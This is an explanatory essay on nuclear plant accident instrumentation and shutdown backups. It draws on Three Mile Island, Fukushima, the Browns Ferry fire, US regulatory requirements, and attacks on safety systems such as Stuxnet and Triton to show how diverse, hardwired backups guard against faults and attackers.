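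The commission blamed the control room as well as the crew's training. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and several instruments went off scale. One commissioner disagreed about the instruments, arguing that their range was adequate but that the control room displayed only part of it and the operators misread some of what they saw. Either way, the operators had enough evidence to suspect a leak, but it was scattered among many less useful signals.

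A relief valve had also stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. There too the pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was at only 9% power and the crew isolated the valve after about 20 minutes, so the consequences were minor. The manufacturer and the NRC both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

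After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to have a direct indication of whether relief valves were open or closed. This is a clear improvement, but a position indicator can also be wrong, as one was in the Halden simulator exercise.

### Car batteries at Fukushima Daiichi

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded electrical equipment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The control room shared by Units 1 and 2 lost its lighting and almost all its instruments. Workers took batteries from vehicles on the site and wired them to individual instruments in the control room, which restored a few readings at a time.

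At about 9:20 p.m. the crew got a reading that showed the water in Unit 1 about 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel. Later analyses indicate that the fuel was already uncovered and that the core had probably begun to melt.

The error came from the way the gauge works. It compares the weight of water in the reactor vessel with the weight of a reference column, a pipe outside the vessel that should always be full. If H is the height of the reference column, ρ the density of the water, g the acceleration due to gravity and Δp the pressure difference between the two, the level h is

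h = H − Δp / (ρg)

The formula uses the same density for the water on both sides. The gauge cannot measure H, so its designers treat it as fixed. If heat boils three metres of water out of the reference pipe, Δp falls and the gauge reads three metres too high. When workers recalibrated the Unit 1 gauge that May, it showed the water more than five metres below the top of the fuel.

The batteries restored the reading, but it was still wrong. A second gauge of the same kind might have shown the same error, because the heat could have emptied its reference pipe too. Radiation and containment pressure gave a better warning, because neither fitted well with a core that was still under water. Radiation rose in the reactor building that evening, and shortly before midnight workers used a small generator to read the containment pressure, which was already above its design limit.

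### A blank screen at Davis-Besse

In January 2003, an internet worm reached the Davis-Besse plant's network through a contractor's connection. Its traffic crashed the safety parameter display system, which collects the most important readings on one screen, for nearly five hours. The plant's process computer was out for about six. The worm did not affect the conventional indicators, which had their own wiring, so operators could still use them.

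This was a mild test because the reactor had been shut down for almost a year for repairs and the screens failed visibly instead of showing wrong values. The crew still had readings because the older indicators did not depend on the network. A plant that replaces those indicators with more screens would lose that protection unless it kept some of the screens separate from the network.

According to NRC guidance, losing information can be dangerous even if every protective function still works. One example is a shared fault in a new digital alarm system. The analyst can assume that operators fail to take the necessary actions, or can justify a lower chance of failure, for example because other indicators would reveal the problem.

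### When the displays show a success that did not happen

NRC guidance warns that a partial start of emergency cooling can be harder to correct than no start at all if the displays show a full start. The crew would have ticked off that step in the procedure, so if the water level kept falling, they might look for a second leak before suspecting the pumps.

The partial flow also buys time, however, so the false indication has to cost more time than the working pump gains. Take a leak of 2,000 gallons a minute and a core that overheats once the circuit has lost 60,000 gallons. If no pump starts and the displays show this, the crew knows within about two minutes and has 28 left. If one pump supplies 800 gallons a minute, the net loss is only 1,200 and the core has 50 minutes. But a crew that believes the displays may notice the problem only when a separate level alarm sounds, say after the loss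 of 20,000 gallons:

20,000 / 1,200 ≈ 17 minutes

That leaves 33 minutes, five more than after the total failure. With these illustrative numbers, the partial start is more dangerous only if the false display delays the diagnosis by more than five minutes. This could easily happen, since the Halden crews took about twice as long when the usual alarms were missing.

By contrast, the same guidance describes unintended equipment starts as normally "self-announcing", because instruments on the equipment reveal them. This is reasonable if those instruments have their own path to the control room, but the crew may not see their signals if they pass through the faulty digital system.

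### What accident instruments have to do

The American monitoring standards grew out of the Three Mile Island accident, according to the foreword to IEEE's *Standard Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Generating Stations* (2002). NRC's *Proposed Revision 2 to Regulatory Guide 1.97*, which the staff drafted in October 1979, cites an older legal basis, General Design Criterion 13, which requires instruments that can monitor a plant in normal operation and during accidents.

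The current approach is in NRC's *Criteria for Accident Monitoring Instrumentation for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), the fifth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.97. It endorses the 2016 edition of the IEEE standard, number 497, with some exceptions. IEEE (2016) covers how to choose, design and qualify the instruments, and its scope includes severe accidents, in which the core is damaged. The standard groups measurements by their purpose:

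- Type A tells operators when to take planned manual actions that have no automatic equivalent.
- Type B shows whether the plant is achieving its critical safety functions, such as keeping the core cooled.
- Type C shows whether the fuel cladding, cooling circuit or containment has been breached or soon could be.
- Type D shows whether individual safety systems are working.
- Type E measures radioactive releases.
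- Type F shows fuel damage and its effects.

A Type D display can show that equipment is operating without showing whether the plant's safety functions are being achieved, which is the purpose of Type B displays. For example, a pump may be running while its water flows out through a break. Crews need both kinds of information, and they need Type B most when they doubt the equipment status.

A display can meet the monitoring standard and still depend on the protection system. In the AP1000, two of the protection system's four divisions provide the safety-related displays that operators use after an accident. A software fault common to all four divisions could therefore disable the automatic actions and these displays at the same time. Westinghouse gave the diverse backup its own displays for this reason.

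### The AP1000 backup's short list

The *AP1000 Design Control Document* lists six kinds of measurement for the backup's displays. Each helps with a safety question but leaves something open.

| Measurement | What it helps operators judge | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage of the generators that feed the rod grippers | Have the rods lost the current that holds them up? | Whether they fell all the way in |
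| Temperature of water leaving the core | Is the core overheating? | How much water covers the fuel |
| Temperature in the hot pipes | Is the circuit getting rid of the core's heat? | How fast the water is flowing |
| Water level in the steam generators | Can they still take up heat? | Whether the passive heat exchanger is working |
| Water level in the pressuriser | Is the circuit losing water? | Whether steam elsewhere is pushing the level up |
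| Temperature in the containment | Has steam escaped from the circuit? | Whether the containment valves have closed |

The list has no measurement of neutrons, pressure or valve position. The generator voltage has the same weakness as the lamp at Three Mile Island, which showed only that the valve had been commanded to close, though to a lesser degree. A reading of zero proves that the grippers have lost power, but it would not reveal a jammed rod. The crew would have to infer a successful shutdown from falling temperatures, whereas a neutron detector would show it directly.

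A short list of backup displays helps a crew under stress, and every extra sensor needs maintenance. The AP1000's operators can also use any other displays that survive. But if they had only the backup's displays, they would open the depressurisation valves by hand without a pressure reading.

The power-off tests before fuel loading cover the displays as well as the switches, and technicians check that the control room can still get the backup's readings. Inspectors also check that the main and backup systems use different display hardware. Technicians have to calibrate the sensors separately to make sure the readings are accurate.

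### Following a reading back to its sensor

A sensor in the plant takes a measurement, and a transmitter turns it into an electrical signal. Other electronics convert and process the signal, and a network or a dedicated wire carries it to the display. Two displays can look different and run on different computers but still get their signal from the same transmitter. If that transmitter is wrong, both displays show the crew the same wrong reading.

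Let the transmitter be wrong once in 1,000 readings, and let each display and its electronics also be wrong once in 1,000. With a shared transmitter, both displays are wrong about once in 1,000 readings, so the second display has added almost no protection. With separate transmitters, each complete path is wrong about twice in 1,000, and both are wrong with probability

0.002 × 0.002 = 0.000004

or 4 in a million, about 250 times less often, provided that the two paths fail independently.

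Operators have to know which sensors feed each display, as the AP1000 shows. Its protection system sends signals to the plant's ordinary control and display systems through isolation devices. These stop a fault in the ordinary systems from reaching the protection system, but they don't stop a wrong reading from reaching the ordinary displays. An operator who compares an ordinary screen with a safety display may therefore be seeing two readings from the same sensor. Agreement with a backup display is much better evidence, because the backup has its own sensors.

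### Checking one quantity against another

Separate sensors of the same type can share an error, as the level gauges at Fukushima could have. Operators can guard against this by comparing different quantities that are physically related. If a flow meter shows 1,000 gallons a minute going into the reactor for ten minutes, the tank that supplies the water should have lost 10,000 gallons. If the tank level has not changed, the crew should doubt the flow meter, the level gauge or its belief about which tank is in use.

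Operators can also compare pressure with temperature, because the boiling point of water depends on pressure. At Three Mile Island's normal pressure of 2,155 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 647 °F, so water at 590 °F has a margin of 57 degrees. At 1,300 pounds per square inch, water boils at about 580 °F, so steam is forming at 590 °F, even though neither reading looks alarming alone. After the accident, the NRC required plants to display this margin to boiling. A crew cannot calculate it from the readings on the AP1000 backup's list.

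Designers can build the same kind of check into automatic protection. EDF and AREVA describe a protection system for the British EPR that, where possible, uses at least two different kinds of measurement to trip the reactor. If two protective functions have to rely on the same quantity, the designers consider measuring it with different types of instrument.

When two readings disagree, operators often cannot tell from those readings alone which one is right. Earlier editions of Regulatory Guide 1.97 recommended that, if a disagreement between two redundant displays could lead operators to defeat a safety function, the plant should have either a further independent channel or a measurement of a different quantity with a known relationship to the first. Measuring a different quantity is usually better, because a third identical gauge could share the fault of the other two.

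Operators also have to know when the relationships they use to check readings stop holding. At Three Mile Island, they used the pressuriser level to judge how much water was in the whole reactor coolant circuit, which works only while there is no steam elsewhere in the circuit. Deliberately falsified readings are even harder to detect, because an attacker might make them agree with each other.

These checks take time that the crew may not have. In the earlier example, the crew needed 14 of its 30 minutes to start emergency cooling, and three two-minute comparisons would reduce the remaining 16 minutes to 10. Designers can save some of that time by putting related readings side by side, so operators do not have to walk behind the panel to find them.

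## What if the control room cannot be used?

Comparing readings helps only if the crew can stay in the control room and the panels' wiring still works. Smoke can force operators out, and a fire elsewhere can damage the wiring and leave the room intact but unusable. Plants therefore have controls outside the control room, but a station that would survive a fire may still depend on the same software as the control room.

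### The Browns Ferry fire, March 1975

A fire at the Browns Ferry plant on 22 March 1975, five years before its failed scram, changed American rules on shutting reactors down. Units 1 and 2, which shared a control room, were at full power. *Fire at the Nuclear Plant* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes how wires from the control room's switches, gauges and alarms ran through the floor into a cable spreading room, and from there to equipment all over the plant.

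A worker in the spreading room was using a candle to check for air leaks where cables passed through a wall into the Unit 1 reactor building. The draught pulled the flame into the polyurethane foam around the cables. According to NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), the workers who fought the fire apparently did not realise that it was spreading on the other side of the wall.

The fire burned for about seven hours and damaged more than 1,600 cables (Taylor and McGrattan, *Response Bias of Electrical Cable Coatings at Fire Conditions*, 2025). Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling equipment and Unit 2 lost much of its own. NRC's *Risk Methods Insights Gained From Fire Incidents* (2001) notes that builders had mistakenly put power cables from two opposite safety trains in the same tray.

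The operators got misleading readings from the panels before the equipment failed. About 20 minutes after the fire started, alarms indicated that Unit 1's emergency pumps were running, and a timer that could have led to a rapid depressurisation started. But another panel showed normal reactor conditions, so an operator switched the pumps off. A later review found that short circuits between wires in damaged cables were the most plausible cause of at least two of the false starts.

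The operators shut Unit 1 down at 12:51 p.m. Starting at 12:55, it lost its normal feedwater, its emergency cooling and most of its instruments, according to CCNR, a Canadian campaign group. The only water still reaching the reactor came from a small pump that normally serves the control rod drives. The crew turned the pump up to its maximum of about 130 gallons a minute, a step that was not in the plant's procedures.

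Boiling away that much cold water removes about 22 megawatts of heat. By the decay-heat formula used earlier, a core like Unit 1's, with a full power of about 3,300 megawatts, would still produce about 35 megawatts one hour after shutdown if it had run for a year. The small pump would not have matched the decay heat until about seven hours after shutdown.

The crew needed more water sooner, and a condensate booster pump, part of the ordinary equipment for making electricity, was still available. It could not push water into a reactor at full pressure, so at about 1:20 p.m. the operators opened relief valves to lower the pressure, and the pump began to refill the reactor. By then the water had fallen from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet.

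At about 6 p.m. the fire disabled those valves too. They closed, and the pressure rose until the booster pump could no longer deliver water. Operators regained control of the valves at about 9:50 p.m., according to a later NRC analysis. This second loss was less dangerous because the decay heat had fallen to about 24 megawatts, and the small pump could supply nearly enough water to remove it.

Neither reactor's fuel was damaged. The crew stayed in the control room throughout, breathing from air packs for a time, so the problem was the cables rather than loss of the room. People also tried to adjust valves by hand in the reactor building, but several attempts failed because of dense smoke. Unit 1 was saved largely by operators' improvisation and by ordinary pumps whose cables happened to run elsewhere.

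### What the rules require outside the control room

General Design Criterion 19, from 1971, requires an American nuclear plant to have a control room from which operators can run the plant safely and keep it safe in an accident. It also requires equipment outside the control room that can bring the reactor promptly to hot shutdown and hold it there, with the necessary instruments and controls. In hot shutdown the chain reaction has stopped, but the coolant is still hot and under pressure.

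The criterion is less demanding about cold shutdown, in which the coolant is below about 200 °F and would not boil even at atmospheric pressure. The equipment outside the control room needs only a "potential capability" to reach cold shutdown through suitable procedures. The criterion does not mention fire. A designer could read it as requiring a second control location, without considering whether a fire in the control room would also disable the controls at that location.

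The NRC began to address that weakness within two weeks of the fire. In an April 1975 bulletin, it told plant owners to check that their emergency procedures covered other ways to shut down and cool the reactor, and the minimum information operators would need. *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) set out the lessons for the NRC, and guidelines followed that May. The NRC issued the binding rule, 10 CFR 50.48, and its detailed Appendix R in November 1980, and they took effect in February 1981, according to the agency's *The Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant Fire of 1975 Knowledge Management Digest* (2014).

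Appendix R covers plants that were operating before 1979. It requires that one train of the equipment needed for hot shutdown stay free of fire damage. To meet this requirement, owners can put a three-hour fire barrier between redundant trains, keep the trains more than 20 feet apart with nothing combustible between them, or enclose one train in a one-hour barrier. The last two options also require fire detectors and automatic suppression.

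None of these works well in a control room or a cable spreading room, where the wires from every train come together. For these rooms, section III.G.3 of the appendix requires an alternative or dedicated means of shutdown that is independent of the cables and equipment in the room. "Alternative" usually means existing pumps and valves with new control circuits, while "dedicated" means equipment installed for the purpose.

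Under Section III.L, that means of shutdown must keep the reactor shut down, keep enough water in it, remove heat and give operators direct readings of the important measurements. It must also be able to reach cold shutdown within 72 hours, even if the plant loses its grid connection. Owners may plan to repair equipment needed only for cold shutdown, but they cannot rely on repairs to reach hot shutdown.

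Since the early 2000s, owners have been able to follow a risk-based fire standard, NFPA 805, instead of these fixed distances and ratings.

### Stations, panels and handwheels

A remote shutdown station and an alternative shutdown panel address different problems, though people often use the terms interchangeably and one panel can serve as both.

A remote shutdown station gives operators somewhere to work if they have to leave the control room. Smoke or toxic gas might force them out while every cable still works, so a station could do this even if its wires ran through the control room.

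An alternative shutdown panel has to work after a fire has damaged the normal circuits. Its wires, fuses and instruments must be independent of the burned area, or the crew must be able to disconnect them from the circuits there. The panel often controls only one train and a short list of equipment.

Local operation means operating equipment where it is installed, such as closing a breaker at its cabinet or turning a valve with a handwheel. It relies on the fewest circuits but needs the most people, who must have access, lighting, a way to communicate and enough time. Smoke stopped such attempts at Browns Ferry, but workers in breathing apparatus adjusted valves by hand during a turbine fire at the Vandellós plant in Spain in 1989.

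### How control moves out of the room

Operators seldom have to leave the control room. Smoke entered it in nine of the 25 serious fires that the NRC reviewed in 2001, but only one crew abandoned it. The reviewers chose the fires for their lessons, so these numbers are not general rates.

At Narora in India on 31 March 1993, broken turbine blades started an oil fire, and smoke entered the control room through the ventilation. The operators left after about 10 minutes and could not return for about 13 hours. The fire also blacked out the station because the cables for both trains of the power supply ran close together. The blackout disabled the alternative shutdown controls for one of the two units. A backup panel therefore needs a separate power supply as well as a safe location.

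The details of a transfer vary, but in a typical pressurised water reactor it goes roughly as follows:

1. The supervisor orders a reactor trip, and an operator presses the switches and checks that the rods are in. If the fire has already damaged those circuits, someone opens the trip breakers at their cabinets.
2. The crew collects keys, radios and procedures. Some operators go to the shutdown panel and others to breakers and valves around the plant.
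3. At the panel, they turn transfer switches. Each one disconnects the control room's wires from a piece of equipment and connects the panel's wires instead.
4. They check where each valve and breaker actually is, because the fire may have moved it, and correct any that are in the wrong position.
5. They establish hot shutdown by feeding water to the steam generators, venting the steam and replacing any water the cooling circuit loses.
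6. They cool the plant gradually until a low-pressure system can take over the heat removal and bring it to cold shutdown.

The last step takes hours even if nothing goes wrong. Plants commonly limit cooling to 100 °F an hour to avoid overstressing the reactor vessel. From 557 °F, a typical temperature after a trip, to 200 °F takes at least

(557 − 200) / 100 ≈ 3.6 hours

Cooling also raises the reactivity, since the temperature feedback described earlier works in both directions. The crew therefore has to add boron before or during the cooldown, so they need a boron supply that someone can control from the panel or out in the plant.

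Transferring control also has drawbacks. The crew loses most of its displays and alarms, and at many plants the transfer switches also disconnect automatic start signals. An operator who moved one of these switches during normal operation could disable a safety function, so plants lock the panels and fit alarms that sound when a switch is moved. Supervisors have good reason to hesitate before leaving the control room, but the fire keeps damaging cables while they decide, and actions outside the room have their own time limits.

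### Commands from an empty room

A damaged circuit can go dead or send equipment a false command. In a hot short, a live wire touches a control wire, and the equipment receives the same voltage as it would from a real command.

At the Armenian plant in October 1982, a cable fire started a feedwater pump in this way. The fault bypassed the normal starting sequence, so the pump ran without lubrication for a time. The control room could not stop it, and electricians had to disconnect it from its power supply by hand. Damaged cables also closed the breakers of generators that were not running, which connected them to the grid and started more fires.

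A transfer switch protects against this only if it disconnects every wire that could still carry a command from the burning room. If it only adds a second set of controls, the operators at the panel might close a valve and the fire might open it again. The switches also have to cover equipment that the crew does not plan to use, because a relief valve that opens by itself can drain the cooling circuit while the operators are starting a pump.

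Suppose a fire could affect 20 such circuits that the crew has not isolated, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of a false command. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The circuits would not fail independently, but the calculation shows why Appendix R requires both a working panel and isolation from other circuits in the fire area.

Isolation can also come too late. In 1985 the NRC warned owners that a short circuit in the control room could blow a fuse before the operators turned the transfer switch. If the panel used the same fuse, its controls would not work when the crew arrived. The remedy is for the switch to connect a separate fuse. In 1992 the NRC warned that a hot short could run a valve's motor while bypassing the devices that normally stop it. The motor could then jam or break the valve before anyone reached the panel, and the switch could not undo that damage.

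### Losing the room or losing the platform

A digital plant can move control to another room without moving each pump's wires. In the AP1000, transfer switches move control to a remote shutdown workstation. According to the *AP1000 Design Control Document*, each switch handles either one safety-related group or the non-safety controls, so one failed switch cannot block the whole transfer.

However, the protection system itself provides this transfer, and the transfer panels are part of its equipment. If a software fault disables all four divisions, the safety controls at the workstation would presumably fail along with those in the control room, because both use the same platform, the digital equipment and software that the divisions share.

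The AP1000's diverse actuation system should survive a software fault that disables the safety platform, but its displays and main switches are in the control room. A crew that had lost both the control room and the platform would have to work at the equipment. It could open the field breakers by hand and fire the explosive valves from their cabinet in the auxiliary building. The AP1000 is better suited to this situation than most plants because some of its cooling valves open when they lose power and air.

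The Health and Safety Executive's *AREVA/EDF EPR Step 2 C&I Assessment* noted early in the British review that the EPR also has a Remote Shutdown Station as a backup to the control room. In 2011 EDF and AREVA revised their safety report to include Class 1 manual controls and displays in both places. This meant operators who had to leave the control room would no longer depend on lower-class equipment. But the EPR's Class 1 protection system is computerised, so a software fault in it could affect both places. The non-computerised backup should survive such a fault, but it helps a crew outside the control room only if they can reach its switches.

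An older plant's shutdown panel may have a few dozen switches and gauges with their own wires. It shows far less than a digital workstation, and operators have to coordinate by radio with colleagues around the plant. But if its wires run directly to breakers, valves and sensors, it can survive a software fault as well as a fire. An owner who modernises the plant could unknowingly lose this advantage by connecting the old panel to the new digital system.

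| Means of control | Control room lost to fire or smoke | Software fault in every protection channel |
|---|---|---|
| Remote workstation on the protection system | Works if the transfer isolates the room | Probably fails |
| Hardwired backup panel in the control room | Out of reach or damaged | Works |
| Hardwired panel elsewhere, with transfer switches | Works if it has power | Works if its wires bypass the software |
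| Breakers and handwheels | Work where people can reach them | Work, but slowly |

American rules treat loss of the control room and loss of the digital safety system separately. General Design Criterion 19 and Appendix R require controls outside the control room, and the NRC's fourth point calls for diverse controls inside it. None of them expressly requires a single location that would remain usable after both losses. This separation is easy to defend if the losses are independent. For example, if a fire drove the crew out once in 10,000 years and the digital system failed once in 10,000 demands, both would happen together about once in 100 million years.

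However, a fire might also cause the software failure. Burning cables can send the protection system unusual combinations of readings, which could trigger a latent defect. Designers can reduce this risk by making the software reject implausible signals, but the estimate of once in 100 million years assumes that the fire has no effect on the software.

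## Would these backups hold against a deliberate attacker?

The estimate of once in 100 million years for losing both the control room and the digital system assumes that the two losses coincide by chance, but an attacker could try to cause both. Most of the failure probabilities given so far have the same limitation because they describe unintended faults.

A diverse backup makes an attack harder because the attacker has to defeat two different systems, but it is difficult to say how much harder. American reviewers judge a backup by a diversity assessment, which considers whether a latent design defect is likely to disable both systems together. A backup can rightly pass this assessment and still be easy to attack, because an attacker does not need a shared defect. The attacker could find a separate weakness in each system, act when the plant is least able to cope, and falsify the readings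 that would warn the crew.

### Why the probabilities no longer multiply

In an earlier example, a protection system failed 5 times in 100,000 demands and an independent backup failed once in 100, so both failed together 5 times in 10 million. That multiplication is valid only if a failure of the first system does not make a failure of the second more likely. For an attack, the calculation becomes

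P(both fail, given an attack) = a × b

Here a is the chance that the attacker disables the protection system, and b is the chance that the backup then fails as well. The backup may fail because the attacker has reached it too, or through an ordinary fault:

b = s + (1 − s) × r

where s is the chance that an attacker who has disabled the first system can also disable the second, and r is the backup's ordinary failure probability. This has the same form as the beta-factor calculation for a partly dependent backup. But an attacker can increase s by spending more time and money, whereas the shared fraction of random faults does not respond to anyone's effort.

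Suppose the attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of disabling the protection system.

| Backup | s | r | Both fail, per serious attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different design, reachable over the plant's networks | 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 in 20 |
| The same, but ten times more reliable | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 20 |
| No network connection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 3 in 1,000 |
| No network connection and ten times more reliable | 0.02 | 0.001 | 2 in 1,000 |

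If the attacker can reach the backup, making it more reliable barely changes the result, while removing the network connection improves the result about 17-fold. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them with measured ones. They are also probabilities per attack, so comparing them with the NRC's limit of one in a million per year would require an estimate of how often a capable group will try, which depends largely on politics.

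Timing matters too. If technicians bypass a backup for ten hours of testing a year, the chance that a random accident falls within those hours is

10 / 8,760 ≈ 0.1%

An attacker who knew the schedule could choose those hours. He might also cause the upset the backup is meant to handle, instead of waiting for a leak that happens once in 1,000 years.

Attackers can also choose a program's inputs. In the earlier example, two separately written programs both failed on 1 input in 10,000, but that rate is an average over the inputs that happen to arise at the plant. On the 1% of inputs that were hard, they failed together once in 100. Someone who had copies of both programs and could falsify the plant's readings might search for an input that defeats both, and any they found would work every time.

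### What the American rules cover

Branch Technical Position 7-19, the NRC's guidance for reviewing diversity, deals only with latent design defects. It always uses "common-cause failure" to mean a failure caused by such a defect in hardware or software. Reviewers may assume that everything the defect does not affect will work, and that a false start does not coincide with another accident. Both assumptions are sensible for a programming mistake, but an attacker could make both false.

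In the safety review, the staff check security features only to make sure they do not make the safety system less reliable or stop it from doing its job. Added security software could delay a trip, for example. This check does not establish whether a feature would stop an attacker. The staff do want applicants to ensure that safety systems offer no electronic path for unauthorised access, and would accept, for example, a hardware device that lets data travel only outwards.

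Cyber attacks come under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, which dates from 2009. The version current in July 2026 requires "high assurance" that plants are adequately protected against such attacks. It covers digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and support systems whose compromise would harm any of these. An owner must be able to detect an attack, limit its consequences and recover from it. The NRC must approve the owner's plan, and its inspectors can examine the detailed procedures.

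The regulation lets owners choose their defences. It does not require a diverse backup or controls without software, so a plant could comply by protecting its digital systems very well. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, petitioned in 2014 to limit which systems owners had to protect, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2021) denied the petition.

Owners must defend against attacks up to the "design basis threat", the official description of the adversary. Its details are secret, but the NRC has described it as focused on non-state actors. Another regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, exempts owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. This gap is significant because the two best-known attacks on this kind of industrial equipment were probably carried out by governments.

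Physical security rules come closer to the right analysis. They require owners to identify target sets, the combinations of equipment and operator actions that an attacker would have to defeat to cause serious damage. Owners must also consider cyber attacks when identifying these sets. This approach assumes an attacker who chooses what to disable, and an analyst could examine a protection system and its backup in the same way. Target sets are secret for good reason, so outsiders cannot judge how thoroughly plants consider a combined attack on both systems.

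### Which versions are in force?

Owners can meet the cyber regulation by following Regulatory Guide 5.71 or an industry document, NEI 08-09. The NRC issued the current version of the guide, Revision 1, in February 2023, as announced in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023). Revision 1 clarified the advice on layered defences and drew on lessons from cyber attacks in the United States and abroad. Revision 2 was still a draft in June 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026).

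The draft accompanies the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen many security rules. The proposal would cut about 19% of the controls in the guide and focus on safety and security instead of general computer hygiene. New applicants under the older licensing routes could also choose 10 CFR 73.110, the alternative cyber regulation written for Part 53, which matches protection to the consequences of an attack. That might encourage designers to add hardwired controls, if they could show that such controls limit what an attacker can do.

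The proposal would also abolish the separate system for reporting cyber attacks to the NRC, because no owner has ever used it. Owners have instead reported incidents through the ordinary safety and security channels. The absence of reports in the separate system is mildly reassuring, but owners can report only the attacks they detect, and a careful intruder would try to avoid detection.

Several of the changes concern insiders. Owners would no longer have to recheck employees' credit histories. Supervisors who see a person often enough to judge his behaviour could skip the annual review. The interval between audits of contractors' access programmes would double to two years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission argues that criminal record checks and daily observation reveal problems better, which may be true. But checks on insiders matter a lot for a hardwired backup, since people on site are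 the most obvious remaining threat to it.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) accuses the NRC of simply trying to save owners money. The NRC estimates that the industry would save between $557 million and about $1 billion over 30 years. The group's criticism is mainly about armed attack. The case against the cyber changes is weaker, because fewer controls could improve security if staff then spend more time on the equipment that matters. The public could comment until 27 July 2026, and the existing requirements apply until the NRC adopts a final rule.

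### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at the gas centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. It damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed while the operators' screens kept showing normal values. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010, but nobody outside the country knows how many of them Stuxnet had broken. Journalists and researchers attribute the program to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

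Ralph Langner, a German consultant on control system security, published an analysis of the code in 2013. He found that an earlier version had interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure, and had replayed readings recorded during normal operation to hide that the protection was failing.

The plant's control network had no connection to the internet, so someone must have carried the program in, perhaps without knowing it. An "air gap" of this kind is a useful barrier, but engineers still have to bring in updates, and any computer they connect to the equipment can bridge it.

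Stuxnet also shows the limits of operators' cross-checks of suspect displays, since an attacker who knows how the plant works can make the false readings agree. The crew would need a reading the attacker could not alter. Langner noted that people in the centrifuge hall could have heard the machines change speed if they had taken off their ear protection. In a reactor, the equivalent might be a gauge with its own sensor and wires, or an operator who goes to look at the pump.

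### Triton

In 2017 intruders reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Much like a reactor protection system, such controllers shut the process down when a measurement passes a limit. The intruders' malware, which investigators called Triton or Trisis, could change how the controllers behaved.

The plant shut down unexpectedly in June, and the staff treated it as an equipment fault. It shut down again in August, and investigators found the intrusion. The controllers used three redundant processors, and a check between them had found a mismatch, which put the system into its safe state before anyone was hurt. Redundancy and a fail-safe design protected the plant, but apparently only because the attackers made a mistake. The check would have passed if they had altered all three processors consistently.

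Triton is particularly relevant to backups because the safety system was the attackers' second target. According to the security company FireEye, they already had a foothold in the plant's ordinary control system and could have shut the plant down from there. FireEye concluded that someone in control of both systems could do as much damage as the plant's physical and mechanical safeguards allowed. The attack is a real example of the case in the formula above, where an attacker who has reached one layer of protection also reaches the next.

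The controllers also had a physical key that could block changes to their programs, a safeguard no remote attacker could have overcome. The manufacturer, Schneider Electric, said that the key had been left in the position that permitted changes, so the plant's staff had turned this safeguard off.

In 2022 the US Justice Department published charges against an employee of a Russian government research institute, who has not stood trial. The controllers attacked belonged to the Tricon product line, a version of which the NRC had approved for reactor safety systems in 2012. Attackers can therefore study and practise on equipment from the same family without going near a nuclear plant, though the same attack would not necessarily work at a reactor, where the networks and access rules are different.

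Neither Natanz nor the Saudi plant was a reactor, and there is no public evidence that the attackers at either site had to defeat a backup like the AP1000's, which has its own sensors and hardwired switches. The two cases are strong evidence that attackers will target safety systems and hide what they are doing, but only indirect evidence of how well a diverse backup would resist an attack.

### What two diverse systems may still share

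A designer can use different electronics in the two systems and still leave an attacker with a single place from which to reach both.

| Shared item | Example | How to separate it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | One company originally developed both of the EPR's computer platforms | Use different manufacturers, including for components |
| Design tools | Engineers use software to configure the chips in the AP1000's automatic backup | Keep separate tools, on separate computers, for each system |
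| Maintenance staff | The same technicians may calibrate both systems | Give each system its own team and test equipment |
| Sensors | The US-APWR's backup takes its signals from the protection system's sensors | Give the backup its own instruments |
| Priority modules | In the US-APWR, both systems' commands pass through the same output modules | Use simple fixed logic, or a separate route to the equipment |
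| Procedures | A single false reading may lead the crew to stop both systems | Require an independent reading before anyone stops a safety function |

Some of these would matter little in an analysis of random faults. For example, a laptop that technicians use on both systems is unlikely to damage both by accident, but it might be the best target in the plant for an attacker.

Suppliers are the hardest to separate, because there are few of them and they buy from one another. *Protecting Next-Gen Reactors* (Lusk, 2025) describes work at Idaho National Laboratory on the supply chains of advanced reactors, which include services and software as well as parts. Developers are designing these reactors around fully integrated digital systems to automate more of their operation. That gives an attacker more shared equipment to attack, unless designers keep some functions separate.

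Separate maintenance teams can help against a lone insider. Suppose 300 people can work on both systems, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of trying to sabotage them. The chance that at least one of them tries is about 3 in 1,000 per year. With two teams of 150 and no overlap, each team has a saboteur with a probability of about 1.5 in 1,000. If these were independent, the chance of one in each team would be

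0.0015 × 0.0015 ≈ 0.000002

or about 2 in a million. But saboteurs may recruit each other, and a determined one may get into the other team's rooms. The true benefit would be smaller, though probably still worthwhile.

### What a software-free path removes

A remote attacker works by changing data or programs. A switch wired directly to a breaker contains neither, so the attacker cannot reprogram it, send it a command or block its signal. The British regulator praised Rolls-Royce SMR's hardwired protection system partly for this reason.

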